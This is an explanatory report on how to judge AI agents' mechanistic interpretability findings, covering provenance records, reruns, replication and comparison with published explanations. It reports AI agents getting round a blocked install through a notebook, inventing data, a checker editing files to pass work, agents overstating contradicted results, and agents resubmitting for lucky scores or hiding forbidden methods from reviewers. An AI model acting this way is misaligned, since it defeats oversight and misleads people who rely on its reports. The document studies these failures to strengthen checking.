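# Acceptance Standards for AI-Generated Mechanistic Interpretability Findings

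## What interpretability agents report and what accepting a finding means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by identifying what its parts compute and how those computations combine to produce an output. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, but language models with access to tools now do a growing share of it. They choose experiments, write and run the code, and report their conclusions about another model's internals. Such a system is an *interpretability agent*. A *finding* is a claim that the agent reports, together with its supporting evidence. An *acceptance standard* is the set of tests that a finding must pass before anyone relies on it for a stated purpose. Researchers have proposed many such tests but have not agreed on a standard.

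### Parts of a model, and ways to test them

The models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each one as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that heads and MLPs all add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so researchers can ask what each one contributed. A *component* is any part that researchers can study separately in this way, and *activations* are the numbers that the network computes on a given input.

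Single neurons make poor units of study because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that supposedly stand for a concept, such as French text or the refusal of a request. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. The dictionary entries come without names, so somebody has to work out what each one means. The rebuilding also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute.

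A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that, according to whoever reports it, carries out a particular task.

Watching activations reveals only correlations, so researchers test causes with *interventions*, in which they change an internal activation and see what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over other inputs. In *activation patching*, the model processes one prompt while a component receives the activation it had on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A patch like this can locate what differs between the two prompts, but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *Steering* strengthens a direction while the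 model writes, to test whether the text changes as expected from the direction's supposed meaning.

### The running example: attention head 9.9

GPT-2 small is an old language model with only 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the indirect-object task, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

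This report will refer throughout to one claim from that work, that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is a "name mover", which attends to the right name and copies it to the output. Wang and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to 9.9, or to either of two similar heads, sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. The more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly they pushed the output toward it (correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

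Ablating all the name movers together lowered the circuit's score by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little of this work took over. The claim that head 9.9 copies names still held, but the result contradicted the claim that the model depends on its name movers. It is easy to conflate these two claims in a report.

### From labeling to experimenting

Early automation used a one-shot pipeline. A person fixed the experiments in advance, and a language model read the results (typically the passages that activated a feature most) and wrote a description. If the description was too broad, the pipeline had no way to produce a counterexample.

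In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the model Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that people had already located. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses, and chooses the next experiments, giving its reasons. It can also write its own prompts. On the indirect-object task, it tested whether an attention head's behavior carried over to sentences about talking instead of giving, and to sentences with a company and a client in place of the two people. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on an answer. The HyVE agent, which Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, has the useful extra step of writing down, before each test, which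 result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. If a hypothesis is refuted, the agent uses it as context for the next attempt.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example of an error the loop can catch. A one-shot pipeline had labeled a feature in a Gemma-2 model as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. For each hypothesis, the agent wrote twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched prompts that should not, and it revised the label when the activations did not match these predictions. Its final label was informal French phrasing.

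It is less clear how often the loop helps. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label outranked the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the hypotheses, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent matched published explanations about as well as a one-shot pipeline did. For now, the clearer advantage of an agent is that it leaves a record of tests that others can examine.

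### Four kinds of finding

Findings differ in how much they assert.

The most modest claim is a **feature label**, which states when a direction is active. The label "informal French phrasing" is false if the feature is inactive on much informal French, or just as active on English. People often take such a label to also mean that the model *uses* the feature to produce French, but that claim needs support from an intervention. Agents are weaker at interventions. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of ten agent configurations on 20 tasks, agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart by their activations but fell well short of it at steering. Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that can turn refusal up or down may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

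A claim about a **component's role** describes what a head or MLP contributes to a task. The claim that head 9.9 is a name mover would be false if the head attended mostly to the wrong name, or attended to the right one but wrote something unrelated to the output. It would also be false if patching in the head's activation from a sentence with other names made no difference.

A **whole-circuit** finding is a claim that certain components together perform the task and, usually, that nothing else of importance does. It can fail even if every role it assigns is correct. The circuit may not reproduce the model's behavior when it runs alone (a failure of *faithfulness*), or the ability may survive the circuit's removal because the explanation left something out (a failure of *completeness*). The indirect-object circuit reached 87% of the full model's score alone, but the backup heads show why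 that figure could not show that the circuit was complete. Agents' summaries of whole circuits need particular care. HyVE named the overall task correctly for up to 83% of the circuits in its benchmark, but it had examples of the task's inputs and outputs, which are often enough to guess the task without looking inside the model.

The most ambitious findings are **claims about a model's dispositions**, such as that it is biased or tends to deceive. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", and an investigator finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. The question is whether the model chose that form because the person is a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, then "this neuron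 detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, but only the first implies bias. The same measurements therefore support opposite conclusions about the model until someone tests sentences that could distinguish the two explanations, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses.

Agents already report at this level. The system in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identified "belief heads" in Pythia-1B. Zeroing one of them cut the model's accuracy at reporting another person's stated belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while its general ability to predict text barely changed. That is good evidence for the head's role. The system also proposes a theory of how language models form beliefs and infer the beliefs of others. This is a much broader claim, and a model that managed the same tasks without any such heads would count against it.

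### Acceptance as a decision

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. But nobody can rule out every doubt about a finding, so at some point a person has to decide whether to rely on it. They may rely on a finding that is wrong (*false acceptance*) or discard one that is right (*false rejection*). With the same evidence, a stricter acceptance threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

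How probable a finding must be before it is worth accepting depends on how it will be used. Let p be the probability that the finding is right, A the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection. Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, that is, when p exceeds A / (A + R). Suppose a feature label only decides which features a researcher opens next. Accepting a wrong label wastes a few minutes and rejecting a good one loses a lead, so R might be four times A, and a probability above 0.2 is enough. If a company would switch off a safety monitor because of the finding, A might be 99 times R, and the probability must exceed 0.99. In practice nobody knows p this precisely, but an acceptance standard can supply evidence that raises or lowers it.

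Khan and colleagues had two language models grade each of HyVE's explanations and counted the lower grade. They argued that crediting a wrong claim does more harm than withholding credit from an incomplete one. That seems right for a benchmark, but it is probably wrong for a list of leads.

The purpose also determines which claim has to be true. The name-mover finding is useful for predicting GPT-2's next word. But deleting the name movers won't remove the ability, even though the finding about their role is correct.

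### Why agents make the question harder

Human researchers make both errors too, but agents increase the volume of work to check. Haklay and colleagues logged 6,382 tool calls in a study of six circuits, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features that need labels. If a person must check every result, the checking may take more work than the agent saves.

Reports by agents also read well whether or not the work behind them is sound. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine agents that carry out AI research and write it up. Most of the unsupported numbers in their papers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so checking only that a number exists would not catch the error. HyVE shows a related gap between plan and execution. Of the four models tried with it, GPT-5.4 produced the soundest validation plans, but only 52% of its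 code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An agent may also have the answer beforehand. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit, including head 9.9, without running any experiment.

### Criteria on offer

Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims meet three conditions. A claim is *falsifiable* if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is *reproducible* if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and if the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the original ones. It is *predictive* if it states what should happen in untested conditions. The translation example shows why they include the third condition. Both readings of the neuron could meet the first two, and only their differing predictions can decide between them.

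The indirect-object circuit provides a real example of prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

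Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility, because their features depend on the training data, and as "maybe" on the other two conditions. These ratings come from a position paper and apply to methods, so a particular finding may do better or worse than the family of methods that produced it.

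Other proposals overlap with this one. Wang and colleagues propose faithfulness, completeness and minimality (the circuit contains nothing irrelevant) as criteria for circuits. Sharkey and colleagues list several forms of validation, including predicting the effects of interventions, building a working replacement for a component by hand, testing on networks whose mechanism is known, and outperforming other methods on a practical task. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every method with simple baselines and reporting results, favorable or not, on five dimensions: whether importance scores agree with the effects of interventions, completeness, stability, causal validity and intelligibility to humans.

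Two proposals concern agents in general. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, proposes independent review, meaning that the system making a claim should not be the only one accepting it.

The thresholds for passing these tests are less well founded. Barez and colleagues admit that their own scheme's success thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration by experiment.

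## Records that let someone else rerun the experiment

Before testing a finding, a checker needs to know what the agent did. A result's *provenance* is the data, code, models and decisions that produced it. *Re-execution* means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the same result. It is a weaker test than replication, which tests the claim again with an independent implementation, but it takes much less work.

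A written report rarely contains enough information for someone else to rerun the experiment. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. Publishing the code helps but still leaves gaps. Of the 24 research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a run.

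These gaps make errors hard to spot. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. Both sometimes tested their methods on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. For each of four kinds of methodological error, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the error (they added it by hand where it was rare). A language model that read only the paper judged 51% of the projects correctly, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it judged 74% correctly but still flagged errors in 30% of the sound projects. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model would probably do better.

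### What a record must hold

Researchers have proposed several formats for these records, and their contents overlap heavily. The table combines them, with the claim that head 9.9 is a name mover as an example.

| Item | What to save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every instruction the agent received, including descriptions of its tools | Nobody could tell whether a prompt had already named head 9.9 |
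| Plan | The hypothesis, method and expected result, saved before the experiment | The agent could choose its test of success after seeing the results |
| Code | The exact version that produced each number | A later edit could change how the ablation works |
| Data selection | The sentences used, how the agent chose them, and any it dropped | The agent could have kept only sentences on which the head copies the right name |
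| Model versions | The exact model under study, and the model that runs the agent | "GPT-2" could mean any of four sizes |
| Seeds and software | The starting values for random choices, and the versions of all libraries | A different random choice of replacement names could change the score |
| Failed runs | Crashes, abandoned hypotheses and every repeat of an experiment | One success in ten attempts would look like one in one |
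| Links | The run and file that support each claim | A real number could end up beside the wrong head |

A plan is only useful if the agent can't rewrite it later. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that adds to its records but never changes earlier entries, files each plan before running the experiments that use it, and labels exploratory claims as exploratory. One command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model.

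That last feature matters because companies withdraw their models. Luo and colleagues had to replace the coding model in one of their two systems because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. Other researchers can still run the code an agent wrote after its model is withdrawn, even though they can't rerun the agent exactly as it was. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends saving every prompt with the name of the model that received it, and using models with public weights where possible. Even then, the same prompt may produce different code the second time, so the prompts are mainly useful for working out why the agent made its choices.

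People are most tempted to leave out the failed runs. *XScientist* (2026) proposes keeping a record of bugs and discarded branches because the final experiment alone doesn't show whether the agent changed its metric midway or dropped a failed baseline. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in the blog post *MechEvalAgent*, write that detours show whether an agent revises its hypotheses in response to evidence.

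Standard tools do little to link claims to evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that W3C PROV, the main web standard for provenance, covers the files, activities and people or programs behind an output, but has no clear place for the connection between a claim and its support. *Beyond fabrication* found errors in that connection, with real numbers attached to the wrong experiments. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its software computes a short code from each file's contents, and the code changes if even one character does. If the agent describes a figure and the figure later changes, the software flags the description as out of date, but it can't flag a description that was wrong from the start.

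It also matters who keeps the record. The K-Dense software compares the agent's folder before and after each command, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is wise. Some agents "reproduced" figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts, and the figures alone would not have shown this. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to cover everything the agent received, each step it took, what it submitted, and the grader's instructions and decision.

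Liu and colleagues converted papers and their code into structured packages with most of the items in the table. AI agents working from these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4% with the original papers and code. But their success at reproducing results rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%, so missing information was only part of the problem. Each package also keeps the reported results in a separate folder. This is worth copying regardless, because it lets a checker rerun the experiment without seeing the numbers it is supposed to get.

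### Running agents in notebooks

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *You and Your Research Agent* how it gets its agents to leave usable records. Its agent, Scribe, works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that alternates blocks of code with text and shows each block's output beneath it. An experiment's code, results and comments end up in one file with a timestamp and a descriptive name. When Goodfire's agents wrote ordinary scripts instead, they tended to make a new copy for every change, which left folders full of files with names like "run_analysis_new.py" and "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py".

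Notebooks also save time, because a large model stays loaded between blocks and the agent can fix a small error without starting again. But a block may depend on a value left over from an earlier block that the agent has since edited or deleted. In that case, the notebook displays a result that its code no longer produces. The remedy is to restart the notebook and run every block in order before relying on it.

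Goodfire also found a security problem. When permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the command line, some identified the notebook as another way to install it. Notebooks therefore need their own restrictions, especially if the agent could otherwise alter the files that make up its record.

A tidy notebook can still contain bad research. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, or mistook a bug that produced 100% accuracy for a breakthrough. One agent described a classifier's F1 score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal". A notebook makes these errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them.

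### What rerunning finds

The best evidence on how interpretability research holds up when rerun comes from MechEvalAgent, an automated checker. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested the checker on 30 research outputs in three groups of ten. The first group came from an agent built on Scribe that tried to replicate known results, including the indirect-object circuit. The second came from the same agent working on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third was code that human researchers had published with their papers.

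MechEvalAgent is a set of agents running on Claude Code that work through a checklist of 23 pass-or-fail items. The *coherence* items include whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan and whether the report includes error bars. For *reproducibility*, the checker runs each block of code to see whether it computes what it should. A fresh session then repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another agent checks whether the new results are within 5% of the originals. For *generalizability*, the checker has up to three attempts to find another model or input on which the finding holds. The researchers ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed each time.

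More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures make the problems look worse than they are. A block of code that crashed could count as a failure even if the agent fixed the problem in the next block, and so could a block that needlessly repeated another. The item on error bars and significance tests can account for the whole coherence figure, since 80% of the outputs failed it. None of the 20 agent-written outputs passed that item, compared with 60% of the human-written ones. The code departed from the plan in 23% of the outputs, which is more worrying.

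A failed rerun also doesn't show that a finding is false. In one human-written project, on how models track characters' beliefs, a notebook wouldn't open because its file lacked closing braces. Someone could fix that in minutes, and it has no bearing on the finding. Another project, on erasing concepts from a model, had no code for the attacks that the paper used to test whether the erasure was robust, so a checker can't rerun an experiment that part of the claim depends on. Rejecting both projects for failing the same test would be a mistake.

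To test MechEvalAgent's judgments, three human experts worked through the same list and reran the experiments themselves. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of judgments. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported another 51 that they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for two restricted versions, one that could read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Both marked too many items as failures.

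This is good evidence that a checker should run the code, but weaker evidence that MechEvalAgent is as good as a human expert. The three experts helped write the paper, and only one of them examined each output, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. They rated the checker's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 extra failures were real. But some disagreements were about how to read the checklist. For instance, the checker and the experts agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant.

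Finding the 20 failures that only humans caught tended to require understanding what a claim meant. In a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages, the agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were an average over the whole task. An expert noticed that the number came from the translation part alone.

### Two errors in detail

In one replication task, an agent looked for the circuit that lets a model turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". It evaluated its circuit using a correlation between logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The difference exceeded the 5% tolerance and appeared in all three evaluations, but the human expert had noticed nothing wrong.

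The cause was a single line of code in which the agent computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, without mentioning this. MechEvalAgent had followed the instructions and used the full dataset. The full dataset gave the better score, so the agent gained nothing from its shortcut, but a reader of the report would have believed that the number described all the examples.

Strict re-execution would have missed this error, because the original code would have used the same 20 examples and produced 0.66 again. The checker found the discrepancy because it worked from the plan as well as the code, and it could then inspect the code to find the cause. This is a good reason to save the plan and the data selection separately, even though the code in principle determines what happened.

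The other error was in the agent's attempt to replicate the indirect-object circuit. The agent's code scored the circuit by dividing its average preference for the right name by the full model's. A circuit that fully reproduced the model's preference would score about 100%, and the published circuit scores 87%. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

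The code followed the plan in this case, and MechEvalAgent passed it on that item. It failed the output on other items, including the one that compares conclusions with results. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data and repeated it even though its own evidence contradicted it. That would be a serious problem for replications of famous results, because the agent may reach the correct conclusion without relying on the experiment. A link from the claim to its output makes the contradiction easy to see. The human expert also objected, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

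### When the checker misbehaves

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. When it was required to copy the code and run it exactly, it sometimes ran only certain functions or silently altered the copy. It also tended to exploit ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving negative verdicts.

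Because of these lapses, a finding could be accepted even though its rerun failed. If a checker repairs a bug before running the code, a successful result shows only that the repaired version works. The checker should therefore keep a record as complete as the researcher's and work from a read-only copy of the files. Otherwise, its claim that the experiment reran successfully is unsupported.

### Why to keep the whole transcript

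The final files from an experiment can also show no sign of cheating that happened while they were being produced. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained other models to do better on benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and eight other problems. A monitoring system then reviewed the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%).

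In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If random error in the score has a standard deviation of two points, the best of five tries will be, on average, about 2.3 points above the model's true score. The model and its code are genuine, and somebody may even be able to reproduce the lucky score, so the only sign of a problem is the history of other tries.

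In other cases, the agent's reasoning was the main evidence. Ten attempts involved training data that imitated the benchmark's format, with plans to hide this from a reviewer. In eight, including some of the same attempts, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden method in its proposal. None of the 39 attempts became the method the researchers reported, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

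These agents were training models and competing for scores, so the 2.4% rate may not apply to agents that label features or look for circuits. The rate also includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. A complete history of runs would expose repeated scoring even if the reasoning did not mention it.

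Chen and colleagues also required the agent to describe its method in a short paper with no results, which the system froze before each training run. A monitor compared this paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code, so any edit required a new review. Interpretability agents could easily work under the same rule, with a frozen statement of the hypothesis and the intervention that will test it.

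### Rerunnable and still wrong

Bai and colleagues call runnable code "necessary but not sufficient" for reproducibility. In one of their examples, validation code checked only whether an answer was on a list, instead of whether it was valid for the task.

The same mistake could occur in a test of head 9.9. Suppose the agent's script counts a sentence as a success if the head copies either "Mary" or "John". If the head copies the right name half the time and the wrong one the other half, the script will report 100% success, although a correct test would give 50%. Even if the agent has saved its prompts, seeds, data and failed runs, and the claim links to the right file, anyone who reruns the experiment will get 100% again.

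The record still has some value here, because a checker who reads the code next to the claim can see that the script never tests which name is correct. But to notice this, the checker has to think about what the experiment should measure, and rerunning it doesn't prompt them to do that.

Reading the code won't help if the plan has the same flaw. In the translation example, an agent could plan to test the neuron only on sentences about male doctors, and then do that. The code would match the plan and every number would be reproducible, but the results still wouldn't show which of the two readings of the neuron is right.

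## Independent replication and agreement with published human explanations

Rerunning an agent's code will repeat any mistake in the design of the experiment, so a checker also needs evidence that doesn't depend on that code. Replication can supply it, but researchers use the word for three different things: a second run of the same agent, agreement between an agent's explanation and one that humans have already published, and, in the strict sense, a fresh test by a different agent or team.

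### Running the same agent again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that repeats a task may make different decisions and reach a different conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis and one quantity to estimate, and collected 4,946 analyses. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as unsound, but the rest still often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Differences between the four models and five prompt versions used explain part of this variation. These were statistical problems, but an interpretability agent makes similar choices when it picks the sentences to test, the type of ablation and the way to score the results.

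Nobody should rely on a finding while it still changes from one run to the next. Even agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs may share a flaw. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents measured trends in the same stock market data. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents on Opus 4.6 chose variance ratios, while 87% of the 100 agents on Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation. Anyone who had run only Opus would have seen unanimous agreement on a choice that Sonnet seldom made. All 150 agents also estimated the trend with the same kind of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had taken in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged this.

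A flaw shared by every run limits how much replication can reduce errors. Suppose an agent wrongly confirms a false claim 20% of the time. If its errors were independent, two runs would both confirm the claim only 4% of the time. But if three-quarters of those errors come from a shared flaw, two runs will both confirm it about 15% of the time, and a hundred runs will all confirm it about as often.

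### A fresh test by someone else

A different team that writes its own code and chooses its own inputs can catch flaws that every run of the original agent shares. Replication often succeeds only in part, so the team has to specify which part of the claim it replicated.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested the claim that a language model writing rhymes already represents the planned rhyme word at the line break. In open models, interventions produced a curve with the same shape as the original, but no probe found the planned word at the line break, as the original mechanism requires. The paper therefore distinguishes reproducing the curve from finding the circuit. Two methods of choosing features also led to different conclusions, even with the same intervention procedure. These results don't refute the original claim, since the mechanism may exist only in larger models, and the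 paper suggests looking for it above 2.6 billion parameters.

Replication in another model can also support a general claim without testing a specific one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for the indirect-object circuit in the Pythia models. It found name movers in every model analyzed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the overall algorithm was similar to GPT-2's. The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. These results are good evidence about how language models tend to solve the task, but they aren't evidence about head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, and replicating a claim about that head requires testing it again in that model.

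Agents can do some of the replication. Wang and colleagues had the Mechanist system reproduce 16 interpretability papers from their claims, without access to the papers or their code, though the underlying model may have seen them in training. Mechanist also has a verification agent that retests supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models.

### Scoring an agent against published explanations

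A newly discovered mechanism has no published explanation to compare with, so agreement with the literature mainly tests the agent. If the agent can recover what experts found in familiar circuits, people may trust it more on unfamiliar ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues ran this test on six published analyses.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
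|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than (complete "from 1732 to 17" with a later year) | GPT-2 small | 12 (8 heads and 4 MLPs) | 2 |
| Acronyms (supply the last letter) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects (recall which color an object had) | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking (recall which object is in a box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

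The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what each component of a known circuit did. It received 20 example prompts and could inspect a head's attention, patch activations, or use the *logit lens*, which shows the output words an internal activation favors. The agent then grouped the components by function and described each group. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of these descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

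Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores. *Component functionality accuracy* is the proportion of components whose description the judge matched to the right published group. *Cluster functionality accuracy* is based on the judge's match for each of the agent's groups. A group's score is the proportion of its components that belong to the published group the judge matched it to. For example, a group of three name movers and one other head scores 3/4 if the judge matches its description to the name movers. These scores are averaged over groups, so a group of one counts as much as a group of forty. *Component assignment accuracy* doesn't use the descriptions or the judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible are in matching groups, and gives the proportion that match.

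The agent analyzed every component three times, using 6,382 tool calls in all, and Claude grouped the results of each analysis five times. The agreement scores were fairly high but usually not perfect. The agent did no better overall than a one-shot baseline using the same model.

High scores on this test can be easier to get than they seem. In the greater-than task, the two published groups are the MLPs and the heads, so an agent could sort the components perfectly without knowing what any of them does. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads have the published label "value fetcher", so an agent that gave every head that description would score about 63% on the component measure.

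### When the published label is in doubt

Human teams sometimes dispute each other's explanations, and even an undisputed label can be an unreliable standard for judging an AI's findings. Tigges and colleagues had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

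The label may be ambiguous rather than wrong. Tigges and colleagues scored heads by their *average* attention to the previous token, and they acknowledge that thresholds for such scores "can be arbitrary". A head that always gave the previous token 45% of its attention would have a high average, even if some other token got 50% most of the time. The published role also describes one step in the indirect-object task, where the head passes information about a name to the next position. The head could do that reliably but behave differently in ordinary text. Resolving the ambiguity would require defining the label precisely and comparing head 2.6 with other heads.

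The value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit are more troubling. These heads are supposed to find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Head 15.5 fit the description well, attending most to the right object in 90% of examples, but head 14.13 did so in only 2%. Under the logit lens, head 24.5 favored a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples. An agent scored on agreement with the published label would lose points for reporting these results accurately and gain points for repeating the label.

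### The same answer by different routes

The three scores also compare only final answers, so they don't reward an agent for testing its hypotheses on new prompts and revising them, which Haklay and colleagues see as the agent's main advantage.

The agent's analysis of head 9.9 is another example of what agreement with a published explanation can hide. In the first results, the head gave 81% to 87% of its attention to the correct name. The agent then swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched in activations from other sentences. It concluded that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published account.

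But it also reported that patching "doesn't transfer specific names", and inferred that the head carries information about position instead of identity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the head copies names. Patching may have failed to transfer names because the agent patched only one head, and the other name movers continued to promote the original name. The agent also claimed that the head works only for human names and fails for companies. If true, this would add to the published account. A judge choosing among six descriptions would probably pick "name mover" anyway, so neither the possible error nor the possible discovery would affect the score.

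### Recalling the answer

The most serious problem is that the model may have already memorized the published explanation, as Claude Opus 4.1 had for the indirect-object circuit. It correctly named the three name movers and all four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, but less accurately. For instance, it listed head 7.6, which isn't among the published heads.

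Claude could recite the answer when asked directly, but this knowledge is easy to miss in its analyses. It never mentioned that it recognized the task, usually described the heads in its own words, and made mistakes. One of the few visible clues was a one-shot explanation of head 9.9 that used the term "name mover".

An agent can also guess well without remembering the published explanation, because a simple task has few sensible solutions and the judge requires only a rough match. Claude consistently denied knowing the entity-tracking circuit, but it proposed that some heads link each object to its box, others identify the box in question, and later ones retrieve the object and copy it to the output. This is broadly what the human researchers had found.

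Studies in other fields have checked directly whether agents recall published results. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test of whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, includes a baseline in which the agent can't run code and must guess every answer. Less than 9% of the guesses were right. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), an agent received a paper's reference and main claim but no data, and had to state the size of the effect. The researchers flagged the paper as possibly contaminated if the agent's answer was close to the published one.

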